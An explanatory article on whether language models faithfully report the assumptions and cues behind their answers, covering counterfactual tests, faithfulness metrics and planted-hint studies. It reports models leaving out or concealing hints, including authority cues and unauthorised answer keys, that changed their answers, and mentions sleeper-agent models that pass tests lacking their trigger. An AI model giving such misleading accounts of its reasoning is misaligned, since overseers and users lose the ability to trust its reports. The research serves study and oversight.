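# Can language models faithfully report the assumptions their answers depend on?

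## What would it mean for a model to report its assumptions faithfully?

Requests to a language model leave details unspecified, so its answers rest on assumptions. The model may state some of these as reasons or caveats and omit the rest. A report of assumptions is faithful if the assumptions it names are the ones that shaped the answer. Researchers in explainable AI and AI safety study faithfulness because people use a model's stated reasons to decide whether to trust its output, and the same model writes both.

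As a running example, suppose a user writes, "Plan a weekend for me in the Scottish Highlands, starting from Inverness." The model returns a timetable with a castle on Loch Ness on Saturday morning, a walk in a remote glen after lunch, a night at an inn on Skye and the coast road home on Sunday. Every leg is a drive, but the user never mentioned a car and the timetable includes no note that one is needed. If the request had included "I don't drive", the model would have proposed the train to Kyle of Lochalsh and a bus over the bridge to Skye.

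### What counts as an assumption

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) offers a usable definition from software engineering, written as groundwork for a benchmark of ambiguous coding tasks. A proposition is an implicit assumption in a program written by a language model if it meets three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative to it would also satisfy the prompt but give a meaningfully different program. The car example meets all three conditions if "program" is replaced with "answer".

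The third condition matters most. Wu counts a difference as meaningful if the two programs behave differently on at least one input that the prompt allows. In one worked example, the prompt asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A seven-line solution returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair existed. The prompt didn't specify either behaviour, and a programmer who expected something different would have had a bug. Renaming a variable is not a meaningful difference, because it doesn't change what the program does.

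Under this definition, an assumption depends on both the request and the answer. Another model might answer the same Highland request with a plan that uses trains and buses, which would not assume that the user will have a car but might well assume that they can manage a suitcase on a bus. *HiddenLens* (2026), a paper on software requirements, defines a hidden assumption more narrowly, as something that any correct implementation needs but the requirement leaves out. It distinguishes hidden assumptions from ambiguity, where the text has conflicting readings, and from vagueness, where the text is too imprecise. "Back by Sunday" is ambiguous, for example, and "not too much walking" is vague. These distinctions help someone who is repairing a request, but they matter less to someone reading an answer. The wider definition is better here because a model that takes "by Sunday" to mean Sunday evening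 has also acted on something the request did not settle.

"Not stated" means not stated in the request. If the answer had opened with "I'm assuming you'll have a car", the car would still have been an assumption, but a disclosed one.

### Four kinds

Suppose the request had ended with "my brother thinks Skye is the best part". That remark is a cue, a hint in the prompt that pushes towards a particular answer. A plan that goes to Skye because of the remark treats the brother as right. The assumption that he is right meets the first condition, because the request gives his opinion without settling whether it is correct. Experimenters like to plant cues because they know exactly what they added.

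The car is a guess. Nothing in the prompt suggests one, so the model fills in what a typical visitor might have.

Other assumptions come from the method the model uses. Suppose a user gives driving times from ten past trips on each of two roads and asks which road is quicker. The model compares the two averages with a t-test, a standard statistical procedure whose usual form assumes the trips are independent of one another. Ten trips in the same snowy week are not independent. Any user knows whether they have a car, but a user unfamiliar with the test has no way of supplying the premise that the trips are independent.

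Answers also depend on factual beliefs, held with more or less certainty, such as that the castle opens on Saturdays or that the inn is still in business. A reason can be accurate and leave such beliefs out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, two grams and one. This explanation doesn't help an observer predict whether the same model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that answer depends on the weight the model attributes to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues describe this as a problem for testing, since an observer who predicts wrongly may have been missing a fact rather than a reason.

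These kinds of assumptions overlap. For example, a guess that the user has a car is partly a belief about how visitors get around the Highlands. "Factor" is a broader term for anything in the input or the model that may affect an answer, including assumptions.

### Why the account can differ from the computation

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of research on the company's Claude models, reports that this takes billions of computations for every word. The strategies in those computations come from training, not from programmers, and the developers cannot read them directly from the model.

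Now the user asks, "Why did you send me through the glen?" The model runs the same procedure again on a longer text, which contains the itinerary and the question. Traces of the earlier computation may bear on the reply, but nothing in the procedure forces them to. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the situation as two functions:

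Y = f(X, U_Y) and Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the decision, Z is the explanation, and each U stands for influences hidden from an outsider, such as the model's habits or randomness in word choice. Both functions use the same trained parameters, but a bias can still affect Y without appearing in Z, while Z draws on whatever usually sounds like a good reason for Y.

A model's explanation of how it did a sum can differ from how it actually did it. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without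 Explaining* (2026) adds that a written chain of reasoning is judged by whether the answer is right, which doesn't require the model to describe itself accurately. Sometimes the written and internal steps do match. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found that the intermediate step the model wrote down, the square root of 64, also appeared in its internal activity.

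### The channels of report

How inaccurate a model's account can be depends partly on when the model writes it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the text the model computes the answer from, so it can help cause the answer as well as describe it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined this in multi-digit addition, using successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Blocking the model's access to a written statement about a carry disturbed its later predictions more than blocking matched random passages did, at least after the last stage of training. Chains of thought from that stage also led to more correct answers than chains from earlier stages, whichever stage's model was given them. Dalton could also read the carry from the network's internal activity, but replacing that activity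 in 64 test pairs never produced the complete answer that a changed carry should give. The study therefore demonstrated an effect of the written carry but not of the internal one, though the replacement may have been made in the wrong place.

A self-explanation is the account a model gives the user with or after an answer. An explanation given after the answer cannot have caused it, and requesting one beforehand may change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists the latter problem among its reasons for doubting self-explanations.

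The user can also ask directly, "Did you assume I have a car?" This question names the assumption, so the model doesn't have to identify it. A "yes" may be accurate, or the model may just be agreeing with a user who clearly suspects it made the assumption. Either way, the answer doesn't show whether the model would have mentioned the assumption without being asked.

A confidence statement is a narrower sort of report. "I'm about 80 per cent sure the castle is open" conveys how strongly the model holds a belief, but not what the belief is based on. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids intelligence analysts to put their confidence in a judgment and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence. The castle may be very likely to be open on a Saturday in June even though the model's information about it is years old. A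 single figure of 80 per cent could reflect either consideration or a blend of both.

### Faithful, plausible, true

A report is plausible if it convinces a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the standard source for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a prediction. It gives the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the reasoning may be the worst outcome here, since the judge would have dismissed an unconvincing one.

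Nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched it, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every explanation would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

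Truth is separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose the Highland answer says "I assumed you have a car", and the assumption did shape the plan, but the user has no car. The report is faithful even though the assumption is false. Now suppose the answer says "I chose Skye for its scenery", when the brother's remark had tipped the choice. Skye does have fine scenery, so the stated reason is true and plausible, but the report is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same observation about whole answers, noting that a wrong prediction can come with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it.

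In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the chain must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound by the norms of its field. They concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but still count all four as jointly necessary. It seems better to leave soundness out, because a user who wants to catch a bad inference needs a report that shows it.

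### Influence and mention

Saying that an assumption "shaped" an answer is a claim about what the answer would have been otherwise. A factor has influence if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the answer. An explanation mentions a factor if it cites the factor as bearing on the answer. A faithful explanation mentions a factor if and only if the factor has influence. Cheah and colleagues give the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The experimenter then changes the question to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model then answers that Jordan wanted the credit, the word "secretly" has influence, and an explanation that still talks about generosity is unfaithful because it doesn't mention that word.

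The request for a Highland weekend doesn't say whether the user has a car, so we can do a counterfactual test by adding "I don't have a car", running the model again and comparing the two plans. All four combinations are easier to see if we also consider a second request, for an afternoon on foot in the centre of Inverness, where the model gives the same plan to drivers and non-drivers.

| Does the car have influence? | Does the report mention it? | Example | Result |
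|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Highland plan opens with "I'm assuming you have a car" | Faithful |
| Yes | No | The Highland plan gives driving legs and no caveat | A hidden assumption |
| No | Yes | The walking tour opens with "I'm assuming you have a car" | An empty caveat |
| No | No | The walking tour leaves cars out | Faithful |

An empty caveat, such as a warning that a walking tour assumes the user has a car, does no harm by itself. But if a model attached that warning to every plan, it would always disclose when a plan depended on a car, and users still couldn't tell from the warning which plan needed one.

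Influence also depends on the model. Cheah and colleagues note that an insertion that sways one model may be noise to another. Two models can therefore write the same itinerary and both say "I assumed you have a car" when only one of them relied on that assumption, so no single list of correct disclosures can apply to both.

An answer can depend on an assumption that had no influence on how the model produced it. Suppose a model returns the same driving plan even when the user has written "I don't have a car". "This plan needs a car" would be a true and helpful statement about the plan, but "I chose this because I assumed you have a car" would be a false statement about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose valuing self-explanations as arguments that bring assumptions to the surface for a person to weigh, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.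 Both points have some merit. A traveller who reads that the plan needs a car can cancel the trip. But if the traveller replies "then do it without the car", expecting the plan to change, the model returns the same plan.

### Why no report is complete

Taken literally, a faithful report would name every factor that influenced the answer, which no report could do. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book on testing organisations' plans, Dewar estimates that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, including ones as basic as "The sun will rise tomorrow". The plan for the Highland weekend relies on open roads, a working car and an inn that has not burned down. These all meet the three conditions: the request does not mention them, the plan relies on them, and the plan would have to change if, for example, a road were closed. Writing down one assumption also brings in others,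 since having a car is of little use without a licence.

Another difficulty is that language models compute along many paths at once, and Barez and colleagues argue that a single written narrative can capture at most one of them. Some of these paths are redundant. In one of their examples, a model's written explanation uses the step 144 = 12 × 12 to find the square root of 144, but the model still answers 12 after an experimenter deletes that step. Details in a request can also be redundant. If a user mentions both a hire car and a parking permit, removing either one leaves the driving plan unchanged, even though the two together determined it. It is therefore not well defined which assumptions a complete report should list.

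Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness graded by degree, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information and a strict yes-or-no standard would fail them all. Researchers disagree about how much omission to accept. Barez and colleagues do not ask for a transcript of the computation, but they do ask for all the critical causes, so they count a chain of thought that omits a decisive hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. They argue that a model has to compress and select when it turns distributed computation into prose, so a missing hint does not by itself prove that the text misdescribes the reasoning. This is right, but it should not fully reassure readers, because the need to compress does not explain why a model would leave out the one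 item that changed its answer.

A rule for choosing which assumptions to report has to come from what the reader needs. Dewar looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning events could well overturn them. In a plan for a romantic dinner, the other person's availability is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. Similarly, under ODNI's intelligence directive, analysts should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it proves wrong. For the Highland weekend, the model would need about one sentence to say that the plan requires a car and that without one the better route is the railway to Kyle of Lochalsh. A user who had asked where to park on Skye would not need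 that sentence.

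## How can an observer find out what an answer depended on?

An observer can use the counterfactual test. It needs only inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply it even to commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect.

### The test step by step

The observer starts by choosing a factor, here whether the user has a car. They add "I don't have a car" to the request and change nothing else. The model then answers this version in a new conversation that contains neither the original request nor the first plan. In the old conversation, the model would probably take the remark as a complaint and revise its plan, which would show how it handles corrections rather than what its first answer depended on.

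Next, the observer compares the answers. This is easy with a multiple-choice question, but the wording of an itinerary changes on every run, so the observer has to pick a feature to count, such as whether any leg requires a car. Most experiments use questions with a few fixed answers, and Mayne and colleagues say that extending their method to free text is an open problem.

The last step is to check the report. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. A short text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to judge whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave 99.8 per cent probability to "neutral" (the text doesn't settle it). When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8 per cent to "entailment"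 (the man must be outdoors). It explained that the man was sweeping the ground. The researchers count this explanation as unfaithful because it didn't mention "greyish".

Only the explanation written after the edit could have mentioned "greyish", because the word wasn't in the original text. For an assumption, the observer should instead check whether the original report mentioned it, because almost any report will mention the car once the request includes "I don't have a car". The observer can also run the request with "I have a car" added. If the model still gives the driving plan in that run, but gives a different plan with "I don't have a car" added, it had been treating the user as someone with a car.

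To check for a mention, Siegel and colleagues search the explanation for the inserted word or its stem, which misses a paraphrase such as "the colour of the building". Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a second language model as a judge, which counts a factor only if the explanation implies that the answer might change with it. In one example they give the judge, an explanation refers to two men by race but gives as its reason that one of them was caught with heroin, so the judge should count the heroin and not the race.

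### Separating influence from chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even if the request doesn't. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. At that rate, two runs of the same question would disagree about 38 per cent of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26), so a single changed answer after an edit would be weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

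An observer can distinguish influence from chance by running both versions many times and comparing the shares. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the share of answers favouring the 26-year-old, now a man, fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Chance seldom moves a share by more than about 14 percentage points between two batches of 100 runs, so the swap clearly influenced the answers. The explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

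Repeated runs cost money, and Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers per question in their main experiments, so results could swing by about 20 points by chance. They therefore pooled information across questions, using a statistical model based on the assumption that related factors have effects of similar size. If gender matters in several hiring questions, for example, that evidence helps stabilize the estimate for another. However, pooling can also make an unusual question look more like the others.

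Siegel and colleagues instead remove most of the randomness by setting the model to always choose the most probable next piece of text. A changed answer can then be attributed to the edit, but this doesn't show how large the effect was. A drop in the preferred answer's probability from 95 to 55 per cent leaves the answer unchanged, while a drop from 51 to 49 per cent changes it. If the developer makes the probabilities available, researchers can measure the shift directly, for example with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It runs from 0 to 1, and "greyish" scored 0.94.

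### Scoring a set of reports

One pair of runs can expose one unfaithful report. To score a model, researchers collect many pairs and count how often influence and mention go together. Suppose they have 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Report mentions the change | Report leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The simplest score is the share of influential changes that the reports mention, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. But a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire request in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, with each coded as 1 or 0. If a and b are the cells in the top row of the table, and c and d those in the bottom row:

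Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here that gives (15 × 72 − 5 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 23 × 77), which is about 0.62. A score of 1 means the reports mention all the influential changes and no others. A score of 0 means they mention influential changes at the same rate as other changes.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the G-mean, which combines the share of influential changes that are correctly flagged with the share of non-influential changes that are correctly left alone:

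G-mean = √(true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate))

In the example, the two shares are 15/20 and 72/80, so the G-mean is √(0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.82. Hase and Potts avoid plain accuracy because it depends heavily on how common influence is. One set of their planted cues flipped a model's answers 35 per cent of the time and another set 16 per cent. Someone who always guessed "no influence" would be right 65 per cent of the time on the first set and 84 per cent on the second.

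The two metrics behave differently in ways that matter for reading published results:

| Reports | Influential changes mentioned | Phi-CCT | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Mention every change | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mention no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mention half of all changes at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same rates as the example, but with influence in only 20 of 1,000 pairs | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

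The correlation is strictly undefined when mention never varies, but Cheah and colleagues treat it as zero. A G-mean of 0.5 is no better than chance, whereas a Phi-CCT of 0.5 is a substantial correlation.

In the last row of the table, influence is rare. The false positive rate is still 10 per cent, but it now produces 98 false mentions against 15 true ones. Only 13 per cent of mentions are therefore true, compared with 65 per cent in the original example. Phi-CCT reflects this drop, but the G-mean doesn't. However, how rare influence is in a test depends mostly on which edits the experimenters chose, so a low Phi-CCT may be due more to the edits than to the model.

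Siegel and colleagues encountered this problem on a dataset of common-sense questions, where only 1.4 per cent of their edits changed Qwen's answer. Short explanations scored better than long ones, largely because long ones mention more words that made no difference. Their alternative, F-AUROC, uses explanations at several requested lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each length and takes the area under the curve. The score runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones, and does not depend on how rarely edits change the answer.

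### Scoring by prediction

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. This property is called simulatability, and it doesn't require searching the explanation for a particular factor. In the version Mayne and colleagues use, an observer, usually another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question. It predicts the model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

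NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they close 9 of the 30 points between 70 per cent and perfect accuracy, so the gain is 30 per cent. A negative gain means the explanations misled the observer. Hase and Potts apply the same comparison to single cases. They call a chain of thought actively helpful if the observer is right only after reading it, and actively harmful if the observer is right only without it.

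The observer in this example was 70 per cent accurate without any explanation. Someone who knows the Highlands can guess that a user without a car will get a different plan. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the effect of this knowledge, but the score still depends on who the observer is. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of one observer, Qwen3-32B, from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, a normalized gain of 34 per cent. A stronger observer, gemini-3-flash, judged a smaller set of cases, and its accuracy rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, a normalized gain of 23 per cent.

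Observers also have biases that an explanation can correct without revealing much. When the model's answer had stayed the same, one observer, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4 per cent of the time without the explanation and 18.2 per cent with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, and it is one, but an explanation could produce some of it just by making the original answer sound settled. They therefore also gave observers explanations that a different model had written for the same answer. These produced most of the same improvement, so only the remainder can be evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

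Hase and Potts reduce the role of world knowledge when they select their test questions. Of the related questions that a language model writes, they keep only those that the observer and the model under test would answer differently. An observer that relies on its own opinion will then be wrong, so observers have to use the model's reasoning.

A score can fall below 100 per cent even when the explanation is good, because an observer can't perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by imagining an observer who always knows the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, such an observer would reach a gain of 77.8 per cent, while real observers reached 35.6 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

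### Choosing what to change

All these scores depend on which changes the experimenters try. Random words are the least biased choice. Siegel and colleagues insert random adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs, ask a language model to rate how natural the results sound, and keep the most natural 5 per cent. This can find influences nobody would have suspected, such as "greyish". But most random words have no effect, and they rarely concern an assumption. In the Highland request, they might produce "a quiet weekend" or "a damp weekend", but they would never mention the car.

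Planted cues are much more likely to have an effect. Hase and Potts insert lines such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the line. Their questions have only two options, so any change of answer caused by the cue is a move towards or away from the suggested answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, point out that such tests can detect failures only on features chosen in advance. Mayne and colleagues add that cues increasingly fail to change newer models' answers, which leaves fewer cases to score. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that a model can't be expected to report a cue it doesn't recognise. Even if that is right, the user still receives a report that leaves out what changed the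 answer.

Matton and colleagues edit whole concepts. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or what each person was doing, then rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced. These edits are closer to the reasons people give and to the assumptions they care about. But the test covers only the listed concepts, which come from the text of the question. A car that the user never mentioned wouldn't be listed unless someone also asked for unstated assumptions.

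Mayne and colleagues mostly avoid editing cases by comparing similar real ones. From a table of heart patients, for instance, they pick two who differ in at most two recorded features, turn each row into a description, and ask the model for a diagnosis. Both patients are real, so the combinations of features make sense. But when two features differ, a changed answer doesn't show which one mattered. The method also needs a table of comparable cases and can't test unrecorded features.

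Nguyen and colleagues start from the explanation, whereas the methods above start from a change and then look at the explanation. They ask the model to write other inputs that would fit the same explanation, then compare its answers to them. If the answers vary, the explanation has left out something that matters, even if nobody guessed what it was. For example, if the Highland plan came with the explanation "I chose these drives because the glen is remote", the model might write requests from a family with a baby and a student without a licence. A different plan for the student would expose the unstated assumption that the user can drive. The result depends on which requests the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that unless an explanation completely determines the answer, it can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. The explanation about the glen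 might be sufficient for users who all hire cars, but not for the general public.

An observer can also ask the model to make an edit that it thinks would change its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ask a model to label a text, edit it as little as possible to flip the label, and then label the edited version. If the label flips, the model has found an edit that changes its answer. But the original answer may have depended on something else, since there are many ways to turn a positive film review into a negative one.

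### Factors that hide each other

Changing one factor at a time can miss real causes. For example, a user might mention both a hire car and a parking permit to a model that plans trips by train and bus by default. If either detail is enough to make the model plan for driving, removing only one won't change the answer, so neither will seem to have any influence. The model goes back to trains and buses only when both details are removed.

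This is called overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a common definition, on which it occurs when two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for an outcome. No member of these sets is then a "but-for" cause, one without which the outcome would not have happened. This makes scoring awkward, because citing the hire car counts as a false mention, while a report that cites neither the car nor the permit counts as faithful.

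*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy to explain the problem. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, even though her rock was the one that broke it.

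Mueller recommends adding factors as well as removing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a very small system to show why this works. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. When X is 1, switching off just one component doesn't change the output, but when X is 0, switching on either one changes the output to 1. Similarly, adding either the hire car or the permit alone to the bare Highland request would produce a driving plan.

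Adding one factor at a time, by contrast, misses factors that matter only in combination. Suppose another model plans a drive by default and suggests the train only if the user mentions both travelling in January and never having driven on snow. Adding either remark alone to the bare request doesn't change the plan, but removing either from the full request does. An observer who doesn't know how the factors combine needs to try both adding and removing them.

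Testing every combination of factors would be thorough, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors give 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, and testing every subset 50 times would take 51,200 runs. Parcalabescu and Frank use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over subsets of the others. This method would divide the credit equally between the hire car and the permit. Parcalabescu and Frank sample a small number of subsets because the full calculation requires too much computation.

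Mueller, writing about components inside networks, noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where the effects of several causes usually add up. Overdetermination seems more likely with the text of requests, because people often give the same information twice.

### Edits that change more than intended

The test also assumes that the edit changes only the chosen factor. "I don't have a car" may suggest that the user is a student or has little money, so the model might replace the inn with a hostel. It also allows for hiring a car, which "I don't drive" rules out. The two sentences could produce different plans, so an observer who tried only one might draw the wrong conclusion about what the original plan assumed.

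Automatic editing makes such mistakes more common. Matton and colleagues found that when their editing model removed a patient's sex from a medical question, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his". Incomplete edits like this make a factor look less influential than it is. Another edit removed an ultrasound result but left a question about "this adnexal mass", which no longer referred to anything. If the answer changes after such an edit, it may only be because the question stopped making sense. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on their own data, one edit changed only a woman's age, putting her in her thirties even though she had reached menopause at 40 or later.

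Even a clean insertion may shift the model's attention to another part of the text and change the answer for reasons unrelated to the inserted word. An irrelevant edit of similar length is a useful comparison. If adding "I have a camera" changes the Highland plan as often as adding "I don't have a car", the changes probably have little to do with transport.

### Consistency or mechanism?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because the tests compare a model's outputs only with each other and not with the process that produced the answer. A model could use one set of parameters to produce its answers and another to produce its explanations, and the answers and explanations could still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also ran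 several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed between tests.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, examines more closely how the model processes its input. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each piece of the input contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Parcalabescu and Frank present this as a small step towards faithfulness, but still class it as a measure of self-consistency. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such comparisons don't assess the text of the explanation. Suppose a model chooses Skye because of the brother's remark and then writes, "I ignored what your brother said." The remark contributed heavily to both the answer and the explanation, so the patterns could match well even though the explanation is false.

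Mayne and colleagues justify behavioural tests by arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and that this is also the main way users benefit from explanations. A traveller who reads "this plan assumes you have a car" wants to know whether the plan would change without a car. The traveller can find out by rerunning the request with that detail changed, without knowing which parameters were involved.

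This is a good reply for questions about influence, because saying that an input influenced an answer means that the answer would have been different without it. It is less convincing for inputs far from those anyone has tested. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, which could pass any number of tests that don't include the trigger. An explanation can also fit the tests and be wrong in more ordinary cases. Suppose a model says it plans drives where public transport is poor, but in fact it plans drives whenever the word "Highlands" appears. Requests for trips to remote glens in the Highlands would all support its explanation, but a request for a trip to a village in the Highlands with frequent trains would show that it is wrong.

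## Do models admit when a planted hint changed their answer?

Models often don't mention a cue that changed their answer. Published rates of mentioning it range from under a fifth to about nine-tenths, depending on the model, the cue and what the researchers count as a mention.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues began this line of research with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted hints in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted ones, but their chains of thought didn't mention the hints.

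Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, mention planted hints significantly more often than other models do, according to Chua and Evans in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

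To measure how often models admit that a hint changed their answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without the hint, keep the pairs in which the model switched to the suggested option, and calculate the share of those in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

### Twelve open models

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam-style questions, first without a cue, then with each of five written cues and one that only reordered the options. The written cues changed the answer to the suggested wrong option in 10,276 runs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the cue in 69.7 per cent of those runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little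 of this variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate varies between studies. It was 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit (one told the model outright to use the information), that the model may have been updated between the studies, and that the judge counted more statements as acknowledgements.

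The measured rate also depends on how acknowledgements are counted. Young's second method searched each chain of thought for words associated with the cue, and sent only the chains without a match to a panel of three judge models. This put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. If a model writes "the professor thinks it's B, but I'll work it out myself" and then settles on B, the word search counts that as an acknowledgement. Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue, so it could reject the same text. Sonnet's stricter test is better here, because a report that mentions the professor's opinion only to set it aside doesn't say that the opinion affected the answer.

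All these rates are for the chain of thought, which the user may never see. Young therefore searched the thinking text and the final answer separately. About 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts contained words associated with the cue, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1 they were much closer, at 95.5 and 72.5 per cent.

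Young describes the gap as suppression, which goes further than the evidence. A word search can't distinguish a model that relies on the professor from one that restates the question. Final answers are also usually much shorter than the thinking before them, and the prompt asked for exactly one option, so some answers may have had little room for reasons. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer misses the cue.

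### Which cues go unmentioned

Young's two methods disagree about which cues models leave out most.

| Cue | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge (%) | Acknowledged, by word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
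| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The Sonnet judge rated models least open about social pressure and most open about cheating. Young suggests that admitting deference to an expert, or to one's own earlier answer, may conflict with training that favours independent reasoning, while a stolen answer key may trigger a trained habit of flagging misconduct. But the professor hint, which ranks second-lowest by the Sonnet judge, ranks highest by the word search. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases did not say that the professor's opinion had influenced their answer.

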